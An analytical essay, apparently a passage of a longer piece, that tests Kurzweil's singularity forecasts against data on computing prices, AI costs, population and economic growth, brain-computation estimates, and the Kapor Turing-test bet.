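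The same data allow a rough test of the model with growing budgets. Epoch AI's sales figures imply that quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025. In the model, fifteen times the spending makes price-performance improve fifteen times as fast. Total spending on computing rose by a smaller factor, but the pace of improvement did not increase by anything close to fifteenfold. The most likely explanation is that better chips have become harder to design and make, so the extra money and computing power went into keeping the old pace.

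By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. An operation on an 8-bit number, a common format in AI, counts as eight bit-operations, so $1,000 bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second. Kurzweil's formula gives about 10¹⁷ for that date, roughly 600 times as much, and reaches 1.8 × 10¹⁴ as early as 2017. *Halfway to the Singularity*, on the blog Letters from Prometheus, finds a similar shortfall, a factor of about 100 in 2023, in data that Kurzweil himself collected.

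The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends Kurzweil's original curve. It adds one graphics card from 2023 to his chart and concludes that the trend since 1900 has continued essentially unabated. But the formula rises by 21 orders of magnitude from 1900 to 2023, so a point that is a hundred times too low falls only about a tenth of the chart's height below the curve. Readers can easily overlook a gap of that size, even though it sets the forecast back by years.

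If price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at the start of 2045. A trillion dollars would then buy about four times the capacity that Kurzweil estimates for all human brains, whereas he predicted it would buy a billion times that capacity. $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ operations per second until about 2092, or 2078 if price-performance doubled every 16 months. At the 1.7-year rate, the choice of threshold also matters more than on Kurzweil's projected curve, because lowering it a thousandfold would bring the date forward by 17 years instead of five.

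So the calculation that produced 2045 no longer gives that date. This is less damaging than it may appear, because the billionfold threshold was arbitrary and, if the estimate for brains is right, factories that produced several times humanity's total brain capacity each year would surely matter a great deal.

AI developers have also obtained far more computing power than falling prices alone would have given them. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Most of the increase therefore came from larger budgets. At that rate, a $1 billion budget would exceed $500 billion in five years, so growth from larger budgets will reach economic limits much sooner than growth from cheaper chips needs to.

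### The falling price of AI answers

The cost of reaching a given test score with an AI model has been falling much faster than the price of computation. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

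In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost of reaching a given score fell at different rates across subjects, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics. The decline also slowed with time, from 66 per cent a quarter when a model had just reached a score for the first time to 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

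This differs from Kurzweil's price-performance, which measures operations per dollar regardless of what the machine does with them. The cost of an answer also falls when researchers find better algorithms, when small models can do what only large ones could before, and when competition cuts profit margins. Chips improving by 49 per cent a year account for only about a sixth of the 13-fold fall, measured in logarithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed about 3-fold of it to better algorithms.

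Cheaper answers may matter more to society than cheaper operations, and the evidence on answers supports Kurzweil better than his own measure does. But the series covers only a few years, and Pplware notes that developers may train models specifically for the tests and that real users don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. The series also measures the cost of repeating what AI could already do, not how soon AI will do something new, so the 13-fold rate cannot simply replace the doubling time in the 2045 calculation.

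### Knees and ceilings

An exponential curve has no distinct part where it begins to steepen sharply, although Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. Each stretch of the curve is an exact copy of the one before on a larger scale, so the position of the apparent bend, or "knee", depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every period, a chart of ten periods seems to turn sharply upwards at about period 7. On a chart of twenty periods, the turn appears at about period 17, and the curve looks flat at period 7.

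In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil concedes that growth stays finite and has no mathematical rupture, and that the break appears only from a limited human point of view. His example is the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 computers in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same length of time, and everyone noticed. This is a good reply, since the growth rate was the same but the population it affected was not a thousand times larger. However, it makes the point at which change becomes dramatic depend on the size of the population, or on whatever other yardstick is chosen from outside the curve. Kurzweil therefore has to specify a yardstick to claim that computing became steep in the early 2020s.

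In *Appendix L*, Michael Bess argues that exponential growth cannot last and that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's achievements equal twenty years of progress at the pace of 2000, and that the same amount of progress would next take fourteen years, then seven. If every step took half as long as the one before, the total would be 14 + 7 + 3.5 + …, or 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But that growth would be hyperbolic. Under exponential growth, with the pace doubling once a decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink ever more slowly and their sum has no limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

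The main objection about limits is that the whole history of computing might be the early part of one large S-curve. Kurzweil replies by contrasting technology with rabbits introduced to Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. He argues that technology draws on a growing stock of tools and knowledge and on the variety of human ideas and market conditions, which do not run out in this way. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but calculates that computing will not reach this limit until after the twenty-first century.

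That answer deals with the ultimate limits of physics. CPU progress slowed long before reaching those limits because chips could not shed heat fast enough. Factory costs and electricity supply could also hold back growth while physics still allowed improvement. Kurzweil's argument would then need a successor technology that overcame the obstacle at a price people would pay.

### Chosen technologies and missing successors

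The 2005 book supports the law with many charts, including ones for memory chips, disk storage, computers on the internet and scientific papers on nanotechnology. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* argues that the examples look cherry-picked, because many technologies have not followed the pattern. Microprocessor clock speed, one of the book's own examples, stalled around the time the book appeared.

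Energy has improved more slowly. According to Pplware, the price of household electricity in the United States fell by a factor of 1.05 a year between 1892 and 1973. This decline was also exponential, but the price took 14 years to halve and 81 years to fall about fiftyfold. Lithium-ion batteries improved by a factor of 1.16 a year from 1991 to 2024. Transport did worse. Airliners cruise no faster today than the first jets did in the 1950s and 1960s, and Concorde, which was twice as fast, stopped flying in 2003.

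Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law applied to all technology, though he thought information technologies showed it most precisely. In 2024 he stated it for information technologies alone. The narrower law fits the evidence better, and it covers more than computer chips. DNA sequencing became cheaper by a factor of 1.84 a year between 2001 and 2025, faster than computing did. But without a rule for recognising an information technology before its price has fallen, the law only describes the technologies that happened to succeed. Restricting the law also weakens the case for later parts of the thesis, since a robot small enough to travel through the brain has to move, find power and avoid harming tissue, as well as process information.

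The claim that a new technology will always take over rests on the fact that it has happened before. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) says Kurzweil treats the exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable. He counted four paradigm changes in computing, which is a small sample. He also identified the paradigms in hindsight, in an industry that people study because it kept improving. A similar list for aircraft would include only propellers and jets.

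GPUs are the best recent evidence for Kurzweil's view. Engineers developed them for video games, and they took over much of the demand for computing as improvements in CPUs slowed. Forecasters did not need to know in advance which device would do this. Yet in Coyle and Hampton's data, GPUs improved more slowly from 2006 to 2022 than CPUs had in the early 2000s. GPUs are also still silicon integrated circuits, Kurzweil's fifth paradigm, which has now lasted longer than relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors combined. Manufacturers stack memory chips in layers, which is a step towards the three-dimensional circuits he expected, but carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon.

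## Long-run history as evidence for a singularity

Kurzweil treats the growth of computing as the latest stage of an acceleration that began with the first living cells, and his evidence is a list of milestones in evolution and technology. If all of history has been speeding up towards a particular date, the singularity thesis does not depend on computer chips alone. Other researchers have looked for a similar pattern in population and economic output, which are easier to measure than the importance of a milestone.

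### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". Its horizontal axis gives each milestone's age in years before the present, and its vertical axis gives the number of years until the next milestone, both on logarithmic scales (source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*). The milestones run from early life, more than 3.7 billion years ago, to the personal computer, and they lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from several thousand years between agriculture and the wheel to a few decades between the telephone and the computer.

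On such a line, the wait for the next milestone is always about the same fraction of the current milestone's age. If that fraction is a half, a milestone 10,000 years ago is followed by others 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 years ago, and so on without end. The waits shrink in the same way as the doubling times of a hyperbola, so *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes the series with an equation that has a mathematical singularity.

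The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. The chart follows the line of descent that leads to people, so it includes points for mammals, primates and the genus *Homo* but none for insects or flowering plants. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), whether such trends were predictive models or a game of connect-the-dots.

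Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 separate lists of key events on one chart. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled the lists, 13 from other people's work and two of his own, and most contained 15 to 20 events. The events scatter around roughly the same line, so Kurzweil did not produce the pattern by choosing events himself.

But separate lists can share a bias. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed in 2006 that if he counted back from 2040 by one human lifetime of 80 years, then two, four, eight and so on, the dates fell near major events. Seven doublings, for example, lead to about 8200 BC, near the beginnings of agriculture. He suggested that the pattern might come from how people remember, since individuals and societies keep less detail about the more distant past.

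The chart's construction also favours a straight line. Each milestone and the next both lie in the past, so the wait between them cannot exceed the earlier one's age. Suppose an author covers billions of years by choosing three events for every factor of ten in age, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Each event is then 46 per cent as old as the one before, each wait is 54 per cent of the earlier event's age, and the points form a perfectly straight line. The line would appear even if important events had occurred at a constant rate and the author had left out more of the old ones.

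Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued that a logarithmic chart of historical milestones points to "now" whenever someone draws it. Moving the present back from 2000 to 1900 makes a 10,000-year-old event 9,900 years old, too small a change to see on the chart. Only the last few points move noticeably, and a historian in 1900 could have replaced them with railways, the telegraph and electric light.

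In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended the chart from its last milestone, about thirty years earlier, to the previous month. He found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a line on two logarithmic axes. He repeated the point in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), his answer to Kelly, and said the chart shows only that evolution and technology accelerated in the past. To project the trend, he wrote, one should plot the years between changes on a logarithmic axis against ordinary calendar time. This answers Drum, but it also means that the best-known "countdown" chart cannot support 2045 or any other date.

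Modis, whose lists Kurzweil used, rejected the conclusion Kurzweil drew from them. In 2021 he pointed out that the accelerating trend implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, each comparable to the internet, nuclear energy, the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure, but he found none. Large language models are an obvious candidate since then, but they would count as only one milestone. People may also need decades to recognise a milestone, which weakens Modis's test and makes the most recent part of Kurzweil's chart equally unreliable.

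### Growth that reaches infinity

Population and output avoid the problem of choosing events, because researchers can fit an equation to a measured quantity. Suppose that a quantity N grows at a rate proportional to a power of its own size greater than one. Write that power as 1 + b, with b above zero:

dN/dt = aN^(1+b), so d(N^(−b))/dt = −ab

N^(−b) = N₀^(−b) − abt, which reaches zero at t = 1/(ab·N₀^b)

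When N^(−b) reaches zero, N is infinite. If b is zero, growth is exponential and N never becomes infinite. Any positive b gives a finite date, although a very small b can put that date extremely far away. If b is 1, 1/N falls in a straight line, so a researcher can plot 1/N against time and see where the line meets zero.

The equation assumes that larger populations grow faster in percentage terms. The usual explanation is that more people produce more inventions, inventions increase food production, and more food supports more people. If the growth rate rises in proportion to population, b equals 1.

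### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American professor and pioneer of cybernetics, applied this reasoning to world population in 1960 with two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Their article in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", argued that people differ from other animals because they communicate and form coalitions, so that crowding can help them grow. As SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts, they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous 2,000 years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the constants, which make the formula

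N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026. The mathematics was serious, but the choice of von Foerster's birthday as the date was a joke, and the fitted date had an error of about five years either way. The table compares the formula with approximate actual population, both at mid-year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
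| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 |

For three decades the forecast was too low. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an October 2026 essay in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall, who says that hyperbolic growth consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections in the 1960s and 1970s.

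Accounts of when the trend broke differ because they measure different things. SciTechDaily dates the break to around 1993, when actual population fell below the formula's prediction. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates it to the late 1970s, when the divergence became visible. Growth rates explain the difference between the two dates. The formula requires annual growth of about 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had slowed to about 1.8 per cent by the late 1970s, less than the formula required. Population had started above the curve, so it took about fifteen more years to fall below it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, said that von Foerster's picture was right just as it stopped being right.

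Falling birth rates caused the break. People kept inventing and food supplies kept growing, but richer and better-educated people chose to have fewer children, so more food no longer meant more people. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and his students had urged people to halve it, so their article was partly a warning, and the failure of its forecast is not simply an error. But they could not have used their formula to predict whether or when the slowdown would come.

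The good fit over two millennia also turned out to be weaker evidence than it looked. The three calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted their date to within 300 years, using the population figures available to him. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the data and found that the hyperbola fits only from about 1700. Before then, population followed a slower curve that implied a singularity in the year 3130. Around 1700 the growth curve steepened about fourfold, which he attributes to industrialisation and fossil fuels, and the projected date became eleven centuries earlier. Extrapolation could also give dates that were too early. Birchenall found that someone who extended Neolithic trends in 200 BC would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

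Yakovenko's own population data from 1700 to 2000 give a singularity in 2030. Because population has fallen below that curve, he replaced the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by decline. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* puts the population at about 8.3 billion, already above that peak, although Yakovenko fitted a World Bank series that runs slightly lower than the United Nations one. The United Nations expects about 10 billion people in 2100. Researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" to mark the predicted date, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

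### Has the world economy been accelerating?

Economic output could still grow hyperbolically without a growing population if machines took over the work of inventors, because an economy can build more machines as it gets richer. This is why economists still study models like von Foerster's.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) fits a small number of exponentials, rather than a single accelerating curve, to estimates of world output over two million years. Each mode has a constant doubling time, and faster modes replace slower ones. In a 2008 article, Hanson put the doubling time at about 250,000 years for hunting and gathering, 900 years for farming and 15 years for industry. If another transition brought a similar jump in growth rate, he argued, the economy would double at least every quarter, and possibly every week. The mechanism he favours is a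 workforce of emulated human brains that factories can copy.

A reader of Econlib (2008) wondered how the world's population could start spending twice as much within a month. Consumers probably could not, so the scenario makes sense only if most of the extra output is machines, power plants and other equipment used for further production, and if construction and mining can keep pace.

Hanson's extrapolation rests on just two earlier transitions, and he called the evidence weak. But Yakovenko's break around 1700 fits a sequence of modes better than one smooth hyperbola. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, used a different statistical method and also dated the start of the change to about 1700. Past growth would determine the date of the singularity if it followed a smooth hyperbola, whereas a sequence of modes gives no date until a new mode has begun.

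David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the hyperbola but added random shocks, so wars, plagues and lucky inventions could push growth off the curve. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. It gives a range of possible futures rather than a single date, and in the median case output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not believe this would literally happen, but he concluded that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the feedback that drives growth could also end in collapse.

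Roodman's date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the agreement is weak evidence for either. Kurzweil chose a threshold on a projection of computer prices, while Roodman's date depends on estimates of ancient output, which nobody recorded. Researchers derive these estimates mostly from population, assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so the early part of Roodman's series largely repeats von Foerster's evidence. World growth since about 1970 has also been slower than Roodman's model predicts from earlier history.

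The American record shows the slowdown more clearly. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon calculated that output per hour of work grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 1.6 per cent a year between 1970 and 2014. He argued that electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and modern medicine had changed life in ways that could happen only once, and that computers had revived growth only briefly, from the mid-1990s to 2004. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* found no acceleration in US economic growth between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

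These figures are evidence against the idea that the economy has been accelerating along with computing. They are weaker evidence about whether it could accelerate in future, because an industry can improve very fast for decades while remaining too small to affect the economy as a whole.

### Cheap computing and the rest of the economy

John Quiggin worked out the conditions for such a change in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005). He doubted most of Kurzweil's book but took the falling price of computing seriously, and asked what people would do with a thousandfold improvement over twenty years. If they mostly did the same things as before, only much faster, computing would become nearly free and its contribution to growth would shrink towards zero. If digital methods instead took over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, each would then improve at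 the pace of computing. Quiggin estimated that the rate of progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990.

Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose the price of computing halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 per cent more in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29 per cent less. After ten halvings, spending is 32 times its original level in the first case and one thirty-second of it in the second. Computing's share of the economy stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one, which is why Quiggin called this case a knife-edge.

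He saw one reason the elasticity might stay near one. In problems such as weather forecasting, each equal improvement in results may require multiplying computing power, so exponentially cheaper computing brings only steady progress. Computing also barely touches some activities. In his longer review, reissued as *Singularity review repost* (2012), Quiggin noted that a haircut takes as long as it did a century ago. As other work becomes more productive, slow-improving services like this employ a growing share of workers and hold back overall growth. His best guess in 2005 was an elasticity slightly above one.

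William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, later tested a closely related condition on the production side. If information can readily replace ordinary labour and materials, cheap computing can take over production and growth will speed up; otherwise, whatever remains scarce will limit output. Nordhaus looked for signs that an economy approaching a singularity should show, including faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. In the version he published in 2021, five of his seven tests were negative. The other two showed trends towards a singularity, but at their current pace they would take most of a century or longer to reach the threshold.

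Nordhaus's data predate the boom in AI spending. Epoch AI's figures show that from 2023 to 2025, the price of computation on AI chips fell to about a third while quarterly spending rose fifteenfold, so purchases of computing power rose about 45-fold. If the fall in price were the only cause, the elasticity would be about 3.5, far above the knife-edge. But AI also became much more useful in those years, and companies bought chips expecting future customers, so the true elasticity is probably much lower. Still, the figures show that demand for computing is not close to running out.

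Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 after reading a debate about AI and economic growth that he judged his 2005 analysis had already covered. In the new subtitle, he says that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He was more open-minded in 2005, when he refused to rule out a burst of extremely fast growth and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

### The $44 trillion scenario

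Jack Clark presented a far milder acceleration in the same October 2026 lecture in which he declared that the singularity had arrived. Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic's economists had modelled an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion in the four years to 2030. That 43 per cent rise equals growth of 9.4 per cent a year, which would double output in 7.8 years. If the figures include inflation of 2 per cent a year, real growth would be about 7.2 per cent a year and output would double in about ten years.

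| Growth | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's hunting mode | 250,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Hanson's farming mode | 900 years | 0.08% |
| Hanson's industrial mode | 15 years | 4.7% |
| Clark's scenario | 7.8 years | 9.4% |
| Quiggin's 70 per cent case | 1.3 years | 70% |
| Hanson's next mode, at its slowest | 3 months | 1,500% |

Growth of 9.4 per cent would be extraordinary for the United States, but China grew at roughly that pace for three decades while catching up with richer countries. That rate is about twice as fast as Hanson's industrial mode, whereas each of his earlier transitions made growth at least 60 times faster. Even in the slowest version of his next mode, output would double about 31 times as fast as in Clark's scenario. Clark's scenario would also show up in the statistics well before 2030, because output would have to reach about $33.6 trillion after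 one year and $36.8 trillion after two.

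## Human-level machine intelligence by 2029

The economy could double every few months only if machines did almost every job that now needs a person. Kurzweil estimated when such machines would arrive by comparing the brain's computing power with the trend in hardware, as Moravec had. He then added time for researchers to work out the brain's methods and reproduce them in software, which gave him 2029.

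### How much computation a brain performs

Kurzweil based his earlier estimate of the brain's computing capacity on the connections between neurons. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, and he assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020. In his 2001 essay, he gave the date as 2023.

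In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil instead estimated the brain's computing power from programs that did the work of a small part of the nervous system. Moravec had found that matching the image processing in a patch of retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that patch, which suggests roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This assumes that other brain tissue does as much useful computation per gram as the retina, and nobody knows whether it does. Similar calculations from models of other regions gave 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, and Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious.

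These figures are for reproducing what the brain does, not how each cell does it. Kurzweil compared this to an artificial pancreas, which measures glucose and releases insulin without simulating individual pancreatic cells. Copying a particular person's mind might require a detailed simulation of every neuron, which he estimated would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

The dates in the last column of the table are based on the AI chips of late 2025, when $1,000 bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second, and on the assumption that this figure doubles every 1.7 years. They are rough because Kurzweil's "calculations" are not exactly 8-bit operations.

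| Calculations per second | Basis of the estimate | Kurzweil's date for $1,000 | Date at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Scaling up from small regions | – | 2024 |
| 10¹⁶ | The same, with a safety margin (2005) | about 2020 | 2035 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Counting connections (1999, 2001) | 2020, then 2023 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁹ | Simulating each neuron (2005) | – | 2052 |

Kurzweil's price trend alone implied that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025. He brought the date forward to 2020 by assuming that specialised chips would multiply price-performance by a thousand and that people would share their computers' idle time over the internet. In late 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chips, which are specialised, still fell short of 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 55. This hardly matters for AI companies, which spend billions, because about $56,000 worth of chips would have reached 10¹⁶.

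Other estimates vary even more widely. In his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith judged 10¹⁵ operations per second more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, but did not rule out that more than 10²¹ might be needed. Hardware is only part of the problem. Japan's K computer reached about 10¹⁶ operations per second in November 2011, but nobody had a program that could have made it intelligent.

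Kurzweil expected the software about ten years after the $1,000 hardware, at the end of the 2020s. He expected it to come from reverse engineering the brain, or working out how the brain operates by examining its parts. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of scan databases were both doubling every year, and working models followed soon after the data.

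One of those models used just over 10,000 neurons to simulate part of the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. Researchers at the University of Texas trained it to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye, and it learned and unlearned the association much as people and animals do. When they deleted parts of the network, its failures resembled those of rabbits with brain damage. But the human cerebellum contains more than half of the brain's neurons, about five million times as many as the model. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never converted progress in brain science into a timeline, so he has not shown that the software would be ready by 2029.

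### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain research institute, criticized this step in "The Singularity Isn't Near," which he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways they considered to get the software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none would succeed by 2045.

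Their main argument, which they called the complexity brake, was that understanding gets harder as it advances. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces passages in which they argued that deeper study of a natural system demands ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories. Breakthroughs also arrive irregularly, and some force scientists to reconsider what they thought they had settled. The brain was their prime example. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them saying that closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons. Faster scanners would not necessarily help, since new data could leave scientists with more questions than before.

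Allen and Greaves doubted that duplicating a brain would avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy that simulating a bird's flight takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy, because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. As for building intelligence from scratch, they regarded existing AI programs as brittle, meaning the programs worked in one narrow area and failed outside it.

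Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He began by complaining that Allen and Greaves cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the book he had written to answer such criticisms. *Kurzweil Responds* (2011) reprints this opening. He then made two substantive arguments.

He began with evidence that software improves quickly. A report by the US president's science advisers described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Programmers already knew how to solve this problem, so the example does not show how long they need to find a method for one they can't yet solve.

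Kurzweil also disputed Allen's claim that evolution precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular task. He argued that the genome is too small to contain so many separate designs. After compression it holds about 50 million bytes, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain, which is less than many commercial programs contain. He concluded that the genome must specify a few patterns that the growing brain repeats many times, and that experience supplies most of the detail.

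The biologist PZ Myers objected to an earlier version of this argument in 2010. A short genome does not make the brain easy to reconstruct, because a genome works only inside a living cell, through chemistry that scientists still cannot fully simulate. Myers was right about this, but Kurzweil's point about repeated patterns and learning turned out to be more useful as a description of how to build an intelligent machine.

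In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the writer and technologist Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued that people can simulate systems they do not understand, contrary to an assumption behind the whole dispute. He expected them to do so by scanning brains.

### The right date by another route?

Brain scans did not produce the recent advances. By 2024, neuroscientists had mapped the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, but nobody was close to a working copy of a human brain. Allen and Greaves were much closer to the truth about brain science than Kurzweil was, but they were wrong that writing the software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

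The advances came from artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple units in layers. As Kurzweil explains in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the connections between units start with random strengths. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the desired one and slightly adjusts the strengths to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network also gives good answers to new questions. A language model learns first by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, so the text itself supplies the desired output. Engineers do not need to know what each connection does.

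Hand-written software has a problem much like the complexity brake. A program with n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of them, or 31 for five rules and 1,023 for ten. Only a tiny fraction of these need to conflict before each correction causes more than one new error. Early AI programs for medical diagnosis ran into this limit. Training a network avoids it because nobody has to write the rules or check how they interact.

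Experts who judged a task by how well they understood it could therefore be badly wrong. Kurzweil gives the example of Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher who studies vision in brains and machines. In October 2014 Poggio said that getting a machine to describe the content of a picture would need another cycle of basic research and was at least twenty years away. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it.

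Kurzweil already knew about neural networks when he wrote his 2005 book, which included them among AI's existing tools. He recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network, told him in 1964 that more layers would overcome its weaknesses. Large networks became practical only in the 2010s, when computing and training data were cheap enough. If computing power determines when a good method becomes practical, a forecast based on hardware can be right even if the forecaster is wrong about the method.

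But part of Kurzweil's success so far comes from errors that offset each other. Computing became cheaper more slowly than he predicted, but companies spent far more on it than his $1,000 benchmark implied. Brain science advanced more slowly than he expected, but a different approach to developing the software proved faster. A forecaster who got the intermediate steps right might have given a similar date with much better reason.

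### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Whether the 2029 forecast comes true also depends on the test used. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). Kapor doubted that a machine without a human body, emotions and experiences could imitate someone who had them.

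Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules. A committee of three chooses three judges and three people for the machine to compete against, none of whom the judges may know. Each judge chats by text with all four candidates for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The candidates may invent their life stories. The machine then has to meet two conditions:

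- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitation would fail the second condition in some trials, because judges who could not tell the candidates apart would rank them at random. A full session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the machine must pass.

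The rules also exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines, inside or outside the body, so that a judge cannot ask an AI system for help.

Kurzweil expected many doubtful claims of success before a real one. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil tried the program himself, found it lacking and did not claim the bet.

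In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online research panel. A participant exchanged messages for five minutes with another person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. A participant who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time.

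| System | Share of judges who took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 21% |

The character was a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With those instructions, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual people did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a machine has passed a Turing test, at least a short one with ordinary judges. The result for ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's words into questions, suggests many of those judges were easy to fool.

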